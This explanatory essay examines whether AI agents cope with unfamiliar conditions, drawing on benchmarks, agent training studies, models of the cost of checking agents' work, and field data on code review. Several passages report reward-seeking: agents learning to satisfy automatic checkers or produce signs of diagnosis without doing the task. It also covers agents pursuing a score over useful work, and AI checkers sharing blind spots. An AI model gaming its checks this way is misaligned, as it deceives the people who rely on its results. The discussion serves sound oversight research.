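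One system was a policy trained by reinforcement learning on one season at one place near South Dakota. The other was a group of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with no training for the task. One agent summarised the measurements, a second proposed an action, a third adjusted the amount, and a fourth reviewed the results and gave the others feedback. A fixed program blocked invalid actions.

The researchers then changed the year's weather, the location and the soil, without retraining either system.

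| | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, language-model agents | 216,390 | 453,956 |
| Reward, trained policy | 340,724 | 4,798 |
| Yield, language-model agents | 4,152 kg/ha | 6,519 kg/ha |
| Yield, trained policy | 5,976 kg/ha | 110 kg/ha |

The trained policy did better on the field it knew, but its crop almost failed on the new one. It used more fertiliser there, including 632 kg of nitrogen per hectare compared with 554 kg on the familiar field. The language-model agents used 98 kg on the new field and earned about 95 times the policy's reward.

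This comparison is very narrow. The policy's million training steps amounted to roughly 4,000 passes through the same season, which did little to encourage behavior that would work in other conditions. A fairer comparison would have used a policy trained on many seasons and soils, which the simulator could have provided. The study also covers only one changed setting, in one simulator.

It is also unclear whether the language-model agents adapted. GPT-5.6 Luna was presumably trained on a lot of text about growing wheat in many climates, so the second field may have been as familiar to it as the first. Conditions changed between seasons rather than during one, so the agents never had to notice that a plan had stopped working. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the result to the feedback between agents, but they didn't run the system without it. For the invoice agent, the result is most relevant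 to a new kind of supplier that runs an ordinary business but sends unusual documents.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

If general knowledge explains such results, a task where that knowledge is of little use is a better test of the optimistic case. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without stated rules or goals. An agent has to try actions, work out how the game responds, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games rely only on very basic concepts, and people can solve all of them, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

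Early scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark were low. The results of GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official test software did not keep the model's reasoning between requests. When OpenAI kept it and compressed long histories instead of losing them, the score tripled. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

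In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). An open-source system that can run offline won a separate competition with a score of 72.56%.

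Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the surrounding software. That is partly right, but the software supplied memory rather than hints, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games. It seems more accurate to say that the model could investigate unfamiliar situations very well if it could remember what it had worked out. A company whose software discards an agent's reasoning may therefore lose much of this ability.

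With the standard software, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the test from $48,090 to $26,098, because the agent solved games in fewer actions.

These results are the best evidence for the optimistic case. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and tracking the game's state in its own shorthand. Weaker agents often failed to make this kind of diagnosis in the AGNI tests.

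However, an ARC-AGI-3 game is obviously unfamiliar, so the agent has no routine to fall back on and must explore from the first move. After a software update, an office agent still has the routine that worked yesterday, and an outdated exchange rate gives it no reason to explore. The games therefore test whether an agent can investigate, but they are a poor test of whether it will notice when it needs to. Trial and error is also riskier with real payments than in a game.

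### What varied training rewards

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments over narrower ones. The prediction comes from a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning.

To see why this is plausible, suppose an agent makes 10,000 training attempts in one simulated office, where the amount to pay is always the last number on the page. The rule "pay the last number" can then earn reward on every attempt, just like "pay the amount marked as due". If the developer instead spreads the attempts over 100 offices, and the last number is the right amount in only one of them, the first rule can earn reward on about 100 attempts. The second rule still works on all 10,000, so training reinforces it far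 more often.

But some undesirable strategies also work everywhere. The framework's example is seeking reward, where an agent might learn to find out what the automatic checker looks at and satisfy that, instead of doing the task as its users meant it. If every checker is perfect, both strategies earn the same reward, as going right and going to the coin did in CoinRun. Adding more offices doesn't favor either strategy, because both succeed in each new office.

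When a checker misses something, an agent whose goal is a correct payment may behave differently from one whose goal is to pass the checks. Suppose the checkers test only that each foreign payment has an exchange rate and that the sum is right. If the currency service fails, the first agent will look for the current rate, but the second could enter any plausible rate. A wrong rate would then be a silent failure, and varied training might have made the second agent very good at producing such failures in unfamiliar software.

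This is a prediction about which strategies training favours, so it doesn't show that a particular agent seeks reward, but it does suggest that developers need better checkers as well as more environments. The AGNI researchers saw a small version of this problem when they rewarded signs of diagnosis. The agent learned to produce the signs but solved fewer changed tasks.

### Training with unclear users and faulty tools

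Experiments that deliberately add problems to training show what variety can achieve. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on customer-service and shopping tasks. In some training attempts, a simulated user was vague, changed their mind or added irrelevant details. In others, tools failed or returned results that were incomplete, misleading or cluttered with irrelevant information.

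The method introduced this noise gradually:

1. The agent starts with clean attempts only.
2. The developer adds noise to some of the attempts at each task and compares success with and without it.
3. Once the difference falls below five percentage points, the noise becomes harder and more common, up to half of all attempts.

This kind of reinforcement learning scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The researchers compared noisy attempts only with other noisy ones, so an attempt didn't lose credit just because its tools were faulty.

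The table gives Qwen3-32B's average success rate over six areas, such as airline bookings and food delivery. The ordinary training used the same reinforcement learning algorithm without noise. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Qwen3-32B | Clean tests | Noisy tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 7.2 points |
| Ordinary training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 8.5 points |
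| Training with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 5.6 points |

Ordinary training helped in both conditions but widened the gap, as it did in the AGNI experiments. Training with noise raised both success rates further and narrowed the gap in every area, leaving only 0.25 points in food delivery. In retail, however, the model still lost 17.1 points to noise, barely less than the 18.0 it lost before any training. The overall pattern was similar for the smaller model.

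The amount of noise in training mattered. When Chen and colleagues put noise into every training attempt, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 13.25% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16% after training without noise and 21.5% with the full method. Its success rate on clean tasks also fell. An agent apparently needs enough clean practice to learn the task, so developers can't just add as much noise as possible.

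The transcripts suggest that noise often stopped an untrained agent from acting on information it had already gathered. In one retail task, a customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained agent found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the return. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the noise-trained agent solved under noise, the untrained agent had gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the decisive action.

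The study is weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of problems. The test noise fell into the same two broad categories as the training noise, faulty tools and difficult users, and the training tasks covered the same six areas as the tests. The study shows that practice with common faults helps with similar ones, as the OpenAgent study also found.

### Can an agent get past the limits of its model?

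No training set can include a tax rule that parliament has not yet passed. Wang and colleagues argue that agents can get around this limit by retrieving information the model lacks.

Their argument starts with the set of inputs that a model could handle after any practical adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that training sets. If Θ contains all the parameter settings that developers can practically reach, and ε is the largest acceptable average error, this set is

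R(Θ) = {x : some θ in Θ has an expected error of at most ε on x}

Wang and colleagues call its boundary the "parameter coverage ceiling". Two kinds of input lie beyond it. Some need information that isn't in the model and can't be derived from the data available during use, such as details of a recent event or the contents of a private document. Others need exact calculation that no version of the model achievable in practice performs reliably.

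Now give the system tools T, such as a search engine, a calculator and a way to ask a person. If E(T) is the set of inputs that some sequence of tool calls can handle, with or without the model's help, the system can reach

R(Θ) ∪ E(T)

This is at least as large as R(Θ), and larger whenever the tools supply something the model lacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is true by definition. It is appealing in practice because E(T) can grow without retraining. When the tax authority posts a new rate on its website, an agent that reads the site can apply it the same day.

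The formula's weakness is that it includes an input in E(T) if some suitable sequence of tool calls exists, whether or not the agent would find it. In PlanBench-XL, every task had at least one open route to the answer, but GPT-5.4 often gave up or got lost. The formula therefore describes what a system could do with ideal choices, and the experiments measure how far agents fall short.

Wang and colleagues' definition also requires more than access to tools. The system must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose between different responses, use an outside resource, and check its result and try again if the check fails. At least one of the available responses must update the model or its prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many current systems meet only some of these conditions, but argue that partial versions already help and that newer systems are moving towards meeting all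 the conditions.

Wang and colleagues accept that larger models help, but argue that scaling alone won't solve the problem because a model can't contain facts that postdate its training. That seems right for the tax rule, but it is less persuasive for a renamed field or an odd document, where a better model may need only the information on the screen. Wang and colleagues also concede that tools can't replace good training, and withdraw an earlier claim that the agentic approach includes everything model training can do.

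A more serious objection is that agents can fail in new ways. A search can return the wrong document, and an error at one step can spoil the next. Wang and colleagues concede part of this but argue that people can inspect an agent's documents and tool results, whereas they have nothing comparable to check when a model answers from memory. Inspection helps only if someone does it, and people have little reason to when a failure shows no obvious sign.

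Diagnosing, searching and checking also take time, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the full process only when the system judges an input to be unfamiliar. Familiar invoices would then go through quickly, but so would an invoice affected by an outdated exchange rate, because nothing marks it as unfamiliar. To keep most of the agent's speed, the proposal has to rely on the detectors that performed poorly after the coin moved.

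### Fewer errors, a smaller gap or rarer disasters

Optimists and pessimists can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether progress "solves" the problem, because they may mean different things by "solves". The table compares the hypothetical invoice agent with three invented successors.

| Agent | Failures, familiar | Failures, unfamiliar | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 10 |
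| Better everywhere | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5 points | 10 |
| Better mainly where familiar | 0.2% | 10% | 9.8 points | 50 |
| Equally good in both | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 1 |

Absolute error falls for the first two successors in both conditions. METR's horizons, the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the noise experiments together give strong evidence that better models generally make fewer mistakes, including in conditions where their predecessors would have failed.

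METR's horizons provide little evidence on whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions closes, because there is no matched set of changed tasks to compare them with. ARC-AGI-3 provides more, since if an agent solves 99.9% of games that are truly new to it, its gap on games of that kind can't exceed 0.1 percentage points. But ordinary training widened the gap in both the AGNI and the noise experiments, and deliberately varied training only partly narrowed it. The gap seems to close where the novelty is obvious and exploring is safe, but there is much less evidence that it closes for subtle changes to a familiar routine.

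The ratio between the failure rates on unfamiliar and familiar invoices also matters. The agent that is "better mainly where familiar" fails half as often on unfamiliar invoices as it did before, but a change in conditions now multiplies its failure rate by 50 instead of 10. Its owner would have seen almost no failures before the change and might well have stopped checking.

There is least evidence that worst cases become rare. A time horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, and an average success rate can rise while the remaining failures get worse. Chen and colleagues also report how often an agent solved a task at least once in four attempts, which measures its best performance rather than its worst. Average results can be badly misleading, as with the trained policy on the wheat field, which had the better record until conditions changed and its yield fell by 98%.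 The Princeton study found only small improvements in reliability over two years of rapid gains in accuracy.

Rare failures also take a lot of testing to rule out. If each unfamiliar invoice leads to a disastrous payment with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no disasters in n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unfamiliar invoices leads to a disaster, a company would need to test the agent on about 30,000 of them and see no disasters. The test invoices would also have to be unfamiliar in the same ways as future ones. Passing a test on invoices with renamed fields is little evidence that an agent can handle the next change in tax law.

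## What mistakes and checks cost when work gets faster

Whether an agent makes money depends on more than its failure rate. Suppose each correct payment by the hypothetical invoice agent is worth $30 to the company, and each wrong payment that nobody notices costs $1,000. Having a person check a payment before it goes out costs $20 and catches 80% of the wrong ones. A caught error yields nothing. These amounts are invented, as are the failure rates of 2% and 20%. A rise from 2% to 20% could come from slightly more slips at each step and fewer of them being caught.

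### When a check pays

If the agent fails with probability p, an unchecked payment is worth on average

30(1 − p) − 1,000p

This is zero when p is 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. If a person checks every payment, only a fifth of the errors still cost $1,000, but each payment costs an extra $20:

30(1 − p) − 200p − 20

| Value per invoice | Familiar (2% fail) | Unfamiliar (20% fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | $9.40 | −$176 |
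| Checked | $5.40 | −$36 |
| Agent switched off | $0 | $0 |

Checking looks wasteful in familiar conditions because it cuts profit by almost half. In unfamiliar conditions, checking saves $140 per invoice, but the company still loses money and would do best to stop the agent.

More generally, a check pays when

cost of the check < p × catch rate × loss from an error

With these numbers, checking every payment is the best policy only when the failure rate p is between 2.5% and about 4.3%. Below that range, checking costs more than it saves, and above it, the agent loses money even with checks. An agent whose failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% skips the range in which checking every payment is the best policy.

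At a 20% failure rate, the $20 check would have to catch 98% of the errors for the agent to break even. People may not be that thorough. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who reviewed the log of an agent's actions missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. An accountant who has just approved 200 correct invoices has little to remind them of those consequences.

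The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can hand a task to an AI and choose how carefully to check the result. If the AI's error rate is e and checking with effort s catches a share φ(s) of errors, the worker gains from checking

e × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ)r − C] − K(s)

Here b is the worker's benefit from a success, ℓ is the worker's loss from a failure, r is the chance that redoing the task succeeds, C is the cost of redoing it, and K(s) is the cost of the check. If b and ℓ are higher for the employer than for the worker, the worker checks less than the employer would like. For example, an accountant who bears a tenth of the $1,000 loss but the full $20 cost of checking would skip the check until the failure rate passed 25%.

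Huang and colleagues also show that a small change in ability can cause a sudden switch between working by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them. A better AI can therefore produce worse results. If the invoice agent fails on 2.6% of payments, the company checks every payment, and 0.52% still go out wrong. If the failure rate falls to 2.4%, checking costs more than it saves, so the company stops, and all 2.4% go out wrong. The company earns slightly more, but its suppliers get more than four times as many wrong payments.

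### One bad day against 19 good ones

At 1,000 unchecked payments a day, the agent earns $9,400 on a familiar day and loses $176,000 on an unfamiliar one, so one unfamiliar day offsets the profit from about 19 familiar days.

Speed multiplies both amounts. If the agent works ten times as fast and the company has enough invoices to keep it busy, a familiar day brings in $94,000 and an unfamiliar one costs $1.76 million. It still takes 19 familiar days to make up for an unfamiliar one, but the company needs much more cash to survive the loss. If somebody takes a day to notice the problem, the agent will have sent about 2,000 wrong payments instead of 200.

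Errors with a shared cause also don't average out. Suppose 5% of invoices are unfamiliar. If they arrive evenly, the agent fails on about 29 payments a day and earns an average of $130 a day, with daily results varying by a few thousand dollars. If they all arrive together on one day in 20, the average is the same, but the agent earns $9,400 on each of the other 19 days and loses $176,000 on that one. An insurer that covers many unrelated houses can predict its losses fairly well, but adding more houses on the same flood plain doesn't help. In the same way, handling more invoices gives no protection when one outdated exchange rate affects every foreign payment.

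A month of 20 working days can also include no unfamiliar days. The company then earns about $188,000 and sees no reason to check anything.

A company can do much better by checking a sample of payments before it releases the rest. Suppose it holds back each day's payments until a person has checked 50 of them, and stops the agent if the person finds four or more errors. It would stop the agent on about 97% of unfamiliar days and fewer than 1% of familiar ones. The table compares the average daily results, leaving out the cost of handling stopped payments by hand.

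| Policy | Familiar day | Unfamiliar day | Average if 1 day in 20 is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $9,400 | −$176,000 | $130 |
| Check everything | $5,400 | −$36,000 | $3,330 |
| Check 50 first | about $9,100 | about −$6,200 | about $8,300 |
| Know in advance and stop | $9,400 | $0 | $8,930 |

The sample works well here because unfamiliar invoices arrive together and the person still catches 80% of errors. If the wrong payments look normal and the person catches only 10% of them, the alarm goes off on about 2% of unfamiliar days. The sample would also help little when unfamiliar invoices arrive a few at a time.

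### GDPval: from 90 times faster to 1.12 times

In most offices, somebody also has to redo the work that fails the check. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) included the time this takes when they estimated in *GDPval* how much time AI models could save. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic office tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks, and other experts compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

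On the 220 tasks in the public set, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. The raw speed ratio is H/M, where H is the expert's time and M is the model's. The corrected ratio assumes that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's work isn't good enough:

H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

R is the review time, and w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues corrected the cost ratio in the same way.

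| Model | w | Raw speed | Corrected speed | Raw cost advantage | Corrected cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but using it would have taken an expert longer than working alone. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task. Adding 109 minutes of review and a 61% chance of another 404 minutes of work brings the expected total to about 360 minutes.

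Making the model faster would hardly help. If GPT-5 finished instantly, the corrected ratio would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. Even if its work were always good enough, the expert would finish only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. The model saves time only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for GPT-5.

An expert could also keep asking for new versions until one is good enough, which takes an average of (M + R)/w. This raises GPT-5's speed ratio to 1.39 and its cost ratio to 1.63, but lowers GPT-4o's speed ratio to 0.46. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this calculation probably underestimates the models, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

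Newer models do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. If ties count as good enough and the other times stay the same, the corrected speed ratio is about 2.3, which is a real saving but still far below 90.

If unfamiliar conditions lowered GPT-5's w from 39% to 20%, the formula's ratio would fall to about 0.93, and the expert would lose time by using GPT-5, even though it would still deliver its work in 4.5 minutes. GDPval's main tasks come with full instructions and files. In a separate test with much shorter instructions, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

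In some respects the formula understates the benefit of using models. It counts every comparison a model lost as work that somebody has to redo. When other experts rated the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, which would be at most about 18% of all tasks. An expert who redid only those would work about 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. The formula also leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work.

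It is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, yet the human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. As Patwardhan and colleagues point out, it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or up to 1.8% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Without any review, GPT-5 would save about $360 per task. If 1.8% of tasks ended in catastrophe, an average cost of about $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel that saving.

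### When work gets cheaper faster than checking does

In GDPval, the review takes over 20 times as long as GPT-5's own work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this kind of imbalance. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their model compares two costs for each task i, where tasks run from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest:

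- The cost to automate is i/K. K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge, so this cost falls as either grows.
- The cost to verify is w × t/S. Here w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out, and S is the expert's experience.

The waiting time t can be milliseconds for an error in code and years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues argue that this second cost falls slowly if at all, because people's time is limited and experience takes years to build. MIT Sloan describes it as a "stubborn plateau".

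A company automates a task if an agent can do it for less than the wage, and verifies the result if this costs less than its budget for checking. This divides work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Adding up an invoice belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, because a second calculation shows at once whether the total is right. Choosing a supplier for a ten-year contract might belong in the Runaway Risk Zone. An agent could write a persuasive recommendation in minutes, but nobody would know for years whether the supplier was a good choice.

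Cheaper automation moves tasks into both of the top zones, so it can increase both checked and unchecked work. The outlook in the model is worse once it includes the loss of experience. People become experts partly by doing routine work, which agents take over. In the model, experience settles at (practice on the job + practice in simulations)/d, where d is the rate at which skills fade. If total practice halves, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of checking doubles at the same wage. More tasks then become too expensive to check. Checking can make this worse, because experts' corrections provide training data for automating more of their work.

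The harm from unchecked work in the model is

(1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

If agents do 1,000 units of work (L), people can verify 60% of it (v), and τ, which measures how closely agents do what people intend, is 0.9, then the harm is 40 units, or 10% of the 400 unverified units. If the amount of work grows tenfold and people can still verify only 600 units, the harm rises to 940 units.

Companies may accept this harm because others bear much of it. Suppose each wrong payment still causes a $1,000 loss, but the company pays only $100 of it and its suppliers pay the rest. In unfamiliar conditions, the company now earns an average of $4 per unchecked invoice, while its suppliers lose $180. A $20 check would save the company only $16, so it has no reason to check or to stop. If it had to compensate the suppliers in full, it would switch the agent off. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict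 liability and compulsory insurance. They add that companies also do too little work on checking because others can use the resulting tools and knowledge for free.

The growing gap between what agents can do and what people can check is a result of the paper's model, not a measurement. It follows from the assumption that computing power keeps growing while human experience is limited. The paper doesn't estimate the size of the four zones in any real economy. It cites a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with one part of the argument but doesn't show that those occupations are losing the ability to check AI's work.

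Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, an AI newsletter, enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether its mathematical sections were "theory slop", included mainly for show. The blog post *Theory Slop*, drafted with AI help, objects that doctors, lawyers and engineers already risk their licences if they sign off on bad work, so it wouldn't be in their interest to leave AI's output unchecked. This is a fair point about licensed professions, and Catalini and colleagues partly agree, since they expect companies to pay for expert checks where liability is high, as in healthcare and finance. The objection is weaker for work such as invoice processing, which usually doesn't require a licence.

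*Theory Slop* also argues, less convincingly, that it is inconsistent to suppose an AI could have human-level judgement and still need people to check it. A very reliable agent might need few checks, but the company needs evidence that the agent is reliable in its current conditions, and past success in other conditions is only limited evidence of that.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) offers a rival model in which markets partly correct the problem. Its agents care about both their company's profit and a score they can earn without doing useful work. If agents spend more of their computing power on the score, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the agents' remaining useful work more profitable, which gives them a reason to do more of it.

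By Pinter's argument, if all companies check their agents more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. More checking therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off, but moving some spending from AI capacity to checking can. The argument is purely theoretical, and it concerns agents with the wrong goals. Lower wages won't reduce errors caused by outdated information, such as an invoice agent's use of an old exchange rate.

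### Can AI check AI?

If human checks are too slow, a company could have a second AI check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because the two AIs may have the same blind spots. More work would count as verified, but errors that both AIs miss would still go through.

The size of this problem depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong payments, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

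m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 8% get past both, which is twice as many. The second checker still catches 60% of the errors that the first one missed.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how correlated the errors of 15 open models were when the models judged whether simple claims were true. The correlation was about 0.25 for the models' written answers, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. With detectors that read the models' internal activity instead, both detectors in a pair accepted 9.1%. The share fell because the detectors were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

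A company gains more by choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from a different developer's model family. With one kind of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Adding many more checkers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes as language models.

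Better AI models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that this similarity increases with capability, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models. The drop in mistakes can still outweigh the rise in correlation. If each checker misses only 5% of errors and the correlation doubles to 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, compared with the 8% above. If such checks cost almost nothing, the invoice agent would earn about $19 per payment even at a 20% failure rate.

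That calculation assumes the checkers stay accurate when conditions change. Gorbett and colleagues trained a system to flag claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. It scored 0.82 for discrimination on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A checker that relies on the same outdated exchange rate as the agent will also confirm every wrong payment.

### Cheap checks and reversible mistakes

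Many checks are automatic and cost far less than $20. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI for work such as mathematical proofs, because the result can be checked without understanding how the AI found it. Software tests can work similarly, but they miss errors in behaviour they don't cover.

Suppose a program compares each payment with the supplier's earlier invoices, costs 10 cents per payment, and catches half of the errors. In familiar conditions, this raises the profit per invoice from $9.40 to $19.30. In unfamiliar conditions, the company still loses about $76 per invoice. Even a free check would have to catch 88% of the errors in those conditions for the agent to break even, and comparing payments with earlier invoices probably works worst when the new invoices are different.

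The example also assumes that mistakes are expensive, but many aren't. A supplier might point out a small overpayment and return it the same week. If V is the value of a success and L is the average loss from a failure, an unchecked agent breaks even at a failure rate of V/(V + L).

| Average loss per wrong payment | Highest failure rate without a loss |
|---|---|
| $30 | 50% |
| $120 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 2.9% |
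| $10,000 | 0.3% |

If a wrong payment cost less than $120 on average, the agent would make money even in unfamiliar conditions, and a $20 check wouldn't save enough to cover its cost. A company can sometimes reduce the loss from a wrong payment, for instance by holding payments for a day so that it can cancel the wrong ones. This would give up some of the agent's speed, but that matters little if the invoices aren't due for weeks.

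The average loss can be hard to estimate because it may depend mostly on rare disasters. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong payments cost $20 each to fix, and the other sends $50,000 to a fraudster. A company that knew only about the $20 mistakes would think it could tolerate a failure rate of 60%. The true average loss is about $520, and the agent starts losing money at a failure rate of about 5.5%.

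## What faster AI work has yielded in practice

The invoice agent's profits and losses are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence of what real organisations gain from faster AI work. Several field studies have measured this, mostly among software developers, whose work leaves detailed records. But the studies measure different stages of the work. Writing code is activity, publishing a new version of a program is finished output, and the program has value only if somebody finds it useful. A large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in output or value.

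### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar ones who had been about as active a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed over 30 weeks. The tools belonged to three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

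The table shows how much each generation added after 21 to 30 weeks, as a percentage of a developer's earlier output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's shared code.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
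| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates for a developer who uses all three kinds of tool. Its figure for releases includes no contribution from autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. Developers also chose when to adopt a tool, and they may have done so just as they got busier, which could inflate the estimates. To check for this, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted it made 23% more commits in the long run, so this bias probably explains only a small part of the 180%.

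Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If one stage produces g times as much as before and people put in the same effort as ever, their best-fitting values imply that the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75/g³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so g is 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and fitted it to the same results it reproduces. Agents also do better than the model predicts at some of the middle stages, because they can take over some of the later work too.

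The increase in new software has not yet led to more use. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the apps released each month in 2025 received about as many ratings in total during their first three months as those released each month in 2024. Downloads of new Android apps were also stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

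Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people just haven't found them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a program like that might be worth a lot even with five users.

Average gains across all developers are smaller than those found in studies of people who adopt AI tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised developers' code contributions by 3.6%.

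### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

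AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same months, the gain was about 1.5 times. The rest came from a rise that all developers shared, and the data can't show how much of that AI caused. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size.

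The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without a comment stayed at about half.

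The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share, because the total more than tripled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none, nine times as many.

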